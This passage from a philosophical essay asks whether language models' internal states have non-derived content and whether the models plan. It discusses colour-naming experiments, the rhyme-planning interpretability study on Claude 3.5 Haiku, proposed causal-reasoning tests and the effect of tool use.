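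Computers often describe a colour by three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of these codes with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. The model could have memorised one of the many lists of colour codes on the web, so the researchers also changed all the pairings systematically, giving each code the wrong name but preserving the relations between the colours. A memorised list would now give wrong answers, but the model scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the pairings at random, which destroyed the relations, it scored only 13 per cent.

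The comparison with random pairings shows that the model relied on the structure of the examples. But Patel and Pavlick looked only at the model's answers, so their experiment does not identify a state that represents this structure.

A sceptic might instead compare a model to a table that groups similar inputs together. Such a table might translate "kitty" into French as *chaton* because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that these groups would themselves represent features of the input. But representing letter pairs is not the same as representing cats, which limits what the argument can show about non-derived content concerning the world. This is consistent with Yetman's position, which leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

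Yetman also does not require that a representation be able to misrepresent. One reason is that errors need not cause failure. A map of Toronto with correct motorways and incorrect side streets can still guide a driver who uses only the motorways. But the side streets count as incorrect only because, by convention, the map represents Toronto. For a state inside a network, a theory of content has to explain what makes the state correct or incorrect, and Yetman's four conditions do not do this on their own.

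### Is the content only borrowed?

Many people would say that even if a model's states have content, that content is derived, because the model learned it from human language. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that the content of human thoughts also originates outside the thinker. Their example is Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She could not think this until she learned the relevant words, and her thought seems to get its content from the sentence she uses. Even her perceptual beliefs depend on evolution, which selected her perceptual systems to represent certain things. They argue that if Alex can still have beliefs, an outside source of content cannot prevent ChatGPT from having them.

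This reply uses "derived" in the same loose sense as Dennett's argument about the robot. In the strict sense, the content of Alex's perceptual beliefs is not derived, because evolution does not interpret or assign anything. The quark example is more difficult because words do get their meanings from convention. It resembles Menary's example of the thought about π. If Alex's thought has derived content, she can still count as a thinker under the content condition because she also has simpler, perceptual states with non-derived content. A model that learned only from text may have no such states.

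Cappelen and Dever also consider the suggestion that Alex's thought is her own because she could decide to use a word in a new way. They answer that a language model can adopt a new meaning for a word on request. But this shows only that the model can follow a convention a user proposes, which it could do even if its content were derived.

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and understands them, and infer that it has the beliefs and goals that such behaviour requires. They do not base their view on probes or interventions. Suppose that researchers find the image that most strongly activates a unit, decide that it looks like a dog's snout, and call the unit a snout detector. The researchers have supplied the content by interpreting the image, but something about the network itself would have to make the unit about snouts. Cappelen and Dever agree with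 Goldstein and Levinstein that language models represent things, but disagree about the evidence for it. Anyone who doubts that a chatbot understands questions will reject Cappelen and Dever's starting point.

Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, takes an intermediate position. Tortoreto calls a language model's intentionality dynamic because the model, unlike a word on a page, can produce an unlimited range of context-sensitive text. On this account, the intentionality is still derived because the model lacks answerability, not because it lacks consciousness or a biological brain. A person who makes a claim can be asked to justify it and held responsible if it is wrong. Tortoreto argues that human ratings adjust a model's answers to norms that people hold without making the model answerable to those norms.

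Tortoreto isolates this difference by comparing language models with human implicit beliefs. Such beliefs also depend on opaque, distributed patterns learned from statistical regularities, but the people who hold them are answerable for what they believe. Tortoreto allows that a machine with a different architecture could become answerable too.

Answerability is a demanding standard. We cannot ask a rat to justify its expectation that there is food on the left, but its place cells have content that nobody assigned to them. One can therefore agree with Tortoreto that language models are not answerable for anything and still hold that some of their internal states have non-derived content in the strict sense. Tortoreto's view is more relevant to whether a chatbot can make a sincere assertion than to whether its activations represent anything.

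### Choosing the rhyme first

The possible-futures requirement concerns what a system does with its content. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model that writes one token at a time can look ahead by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that an automatic method finds without labelled examples. Researchers then name the features by looking at what activates them, and trace how they influence one another as the model produces an output.

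The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" at the same point, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme.

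These interventions show that the feature affects more than the last word, because the model changed the rest of the line to lead up to the new ending. They also partly answer Cappelen and Dever's worry about labels, since a feature named after the wrong word would not have produced these results.

It is unclear whether this counts as planning by the standard that Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban player, which requires an agent to evaluate possible actions by predicting their consequences. Claude chose an ending and composed a line towards it, and at least one other ending was available. But the interventions do not show that it worked out a line for each ending and compared them. A poet may choose "rabbit" because it rhymes and then write a line that ends with it, without considering how the alternatives would turn out.

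It is also unclear whether the feature represents the animal or the word. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same research found features that respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate circuitry to express it in each language. Such features are better candidates for representing things than features tied to one spelling. But the rhyme depends on the sound of an English word, while the carrot and the hunger fit the animal, so the model may have used information about both the word and the animal.

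Planning words can involve planning about the world. Someone who gives directions over the phone chooses only words, but has to work out where each turn leads. Good directions from a language model are weaker evidence of such planning, because the model may have read directions for the same journey. A better test would be to tell it that a bridge on every familiar route has closed, and see whether its new directions work. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes usually failed when they had to make a detour. We cannot infer from Claude's rhyming how it would do on this test.

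### Learning about causes without acting

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that generative AI lacks the grounding that living creatures get from action. An animal has to learn how its movements change what it senses, because its survival depends on controlling those changes. Acting also lets it test its model of the world and find where the model is wrong. A language model, by contrast, learns passively from text that people produced. Pezzulo and colleagues think genuine understanding requires acting on the world as animals do.

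The agent that only watched the sniffing rat in the maze shows what passive learning can miss. It would soon have corrected its mistake if it had chosen its own direction at random.

But people write about what happened when they intervened, for example by turning a tap or giving a drug to randomly chosen patients in an experiment. A model could learn about the effects of actions from such reports without acting itself. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2023 that systems trained passively on examples of experiments could learn a general strategy for discovering causes. Once these systems were able to act, they could use the strategy to work out causal connections they had not encountered in training. This suggests that a system can learn to reason about interventions through passive training, although it cannot test its conclusions during that training.

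Tests of causal reasoning in language models have to rule out memorised answers. Samuel Musker and Ellie Pavlick adapted an experiment on how people use words such as "mop". In one story, Jane makes an object from thick cloth and a long stick to wipe up water, and John later uses it for that purpose. Other versions changed why Jane made the object, what it was like or how John used it. In people's judgements, the object's structure and use matter more than the reason someone made it, because they affect the result more directly. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. It might have used a causal model, or it might have learned from text how people apply such words. Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models.

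Results were less favourable on a puzzle in which Cheryl tells one friend the month of her birthday and another the day, and readers have to work out the date from what the friends say about each other's knowledge. This involves counterfactual reasoning, such as "if it were the 19th, he would already know". Fernando Perez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin found that GPT-4 solved the version available on the internet flawlessly but did badly when they changed incidental details such as the names and dates. GPT-4's success on the original was therefore poor evidence that it could do the reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite similar failures in GPT-4o.

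Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the failures do not show what language models can do now. The experiments are more useful as a guide to designing tests. Suppose researchers describe an invented machine in which a switch turns on a lamp and a bell. They can then ask three questions:

1. The lamp is on. Is the bell probably ringing? It is, because the switch is probably on.
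2. If someone unscrews the lamp while the switch is on, will the bell stop? It will not, because the lamp does not control the bell.
3. The switch was on and both devices were working. Would the bell have rung if the switch had been off? It would not.

A model that had learned only that lamps and bells go together would get the second question wrong. Researchers could guard against memorised answers by using invented names and changing which part controls which, as Patel and Pavlick did with colours. Correct answers alone would not show whether the model had used an internal state that represents the connection between the switch and the bell, so researchers could then look for such a state and check whether altering it changes the answers to the first and third questions in the right way.

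### What tools add

Many language models can now search the web, run programs and change files. A model repairing a program, for example, can edit a line, run the tests, read the results and try again. What it reads next depends on what it did, whereas during pretraining the next word in a text was the same whatever the model predicted.

On a function-based account, it matters whether this feedback shaped the model's states during training. If developers reward a model for repairs that work, and not just for answers that raters like, its states more plausibly represent the program. But if a model receives tools only after training, its states do not gain new functions merely because its words now have effects. Pezzulo and colleagues' account gives more reason to think that acting after training matters, because the model can then test its predictions, though it would still lack an animal's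 need to control its own body.

Tools can also make it harder to tell whether a model predicts anything. A model that tries 20 repairs and keeps the one that works need not have predicted the effect of any of them. If a model uses a physics simulator to find out whether a bridge will hold, the simulator computes the consequences, and the simulator's states have the meanings that engineers gave them. Clark might regard the model and the simulator as parts of one cognitive system. But under the possible-futures requirement, that combined system would be the candidate for cognition, not the language model alone.

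Actions that cannot be undone provide a better test, because the model cannot rely on trial and error. A model that has to free disk space might find a large folder, discover that it contains the only copy of the user's photographs, and delete something else. It may have predicted what deleting the folder would do, or it may simply have learned to be cautious with photographs. To tell which, researchers could add a program that will overwrite the photographs unless the model deletes the program at once. General caution would then lead to the wrong choice, while a model that predicted the consequences would delete the program.

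Even passing such a test would not show that the model has goals of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the behaviour of language models is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

### What each verdict assumes

Whether a language model satisfies either criterion depends on both evidence and philosophical premises. The main verdicts need the following:

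| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model's text does not satisfy the content condition | Conventions or readers give the text any meaning it has |
| Some internal states have non-derived content about language | The model uses these states to track features of language, and training can fix content without anyone assigning it |
| Some internal states have non-derived content about the world | In addition, training favoured the states because they tracked things beyond the text |
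| The model considers possible futures when it writes | Writing is a kind of action, and choosing an ending involves working out where different choices would lead |
| The model considers possible futures in the world | It predicts the effects of untried actions from an internal model, without relying on memorised answers or an outside simulator |

The second verdict has the best support. The encoding of grammatical number passes tests of decoding, causal use and generalisation, and nobody chose which activations would carry it. Anyone who rejects the verdict must therefore reject the philosophical premise. Egan would treat "plural" as a useful gloss on the activations, Bickhard would ask whether the model can detect its own errors, and Searle would deny that a program's states can have content merely because of the role they play.

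The third verdict is less secure. The map in Llama-2 shows that a model can carry information about places. But a probe cannot show that training favoured this information because it tracked places, rather than only patterns in what people write about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this may be a false contrast, because a state could help predict text about Paris by tracking the city.

The two verdicts about possible futures also differ in strength. The rhyming study offers some support for the first, but it shows more clearly that the model aims at an ending than that it compares alternatives. The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied tracked possible futures that they could only observe, whereas the requirement concerns what would follow from the system's own actions.

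A model might meet both criteria with respect to language but neither with respect to the world. It would then have states that are about words without anyone having assigned them that content, and it would use them to work out how a sentence could continue. Adams and Aizawa would still ask whether its processes are of the right causal kind, and Corcoran and colleagues proposed their criterion only for living organisms. Someone who sets aside both restrictions would have to accept that a system can be cognitive even if it thinks only about words.
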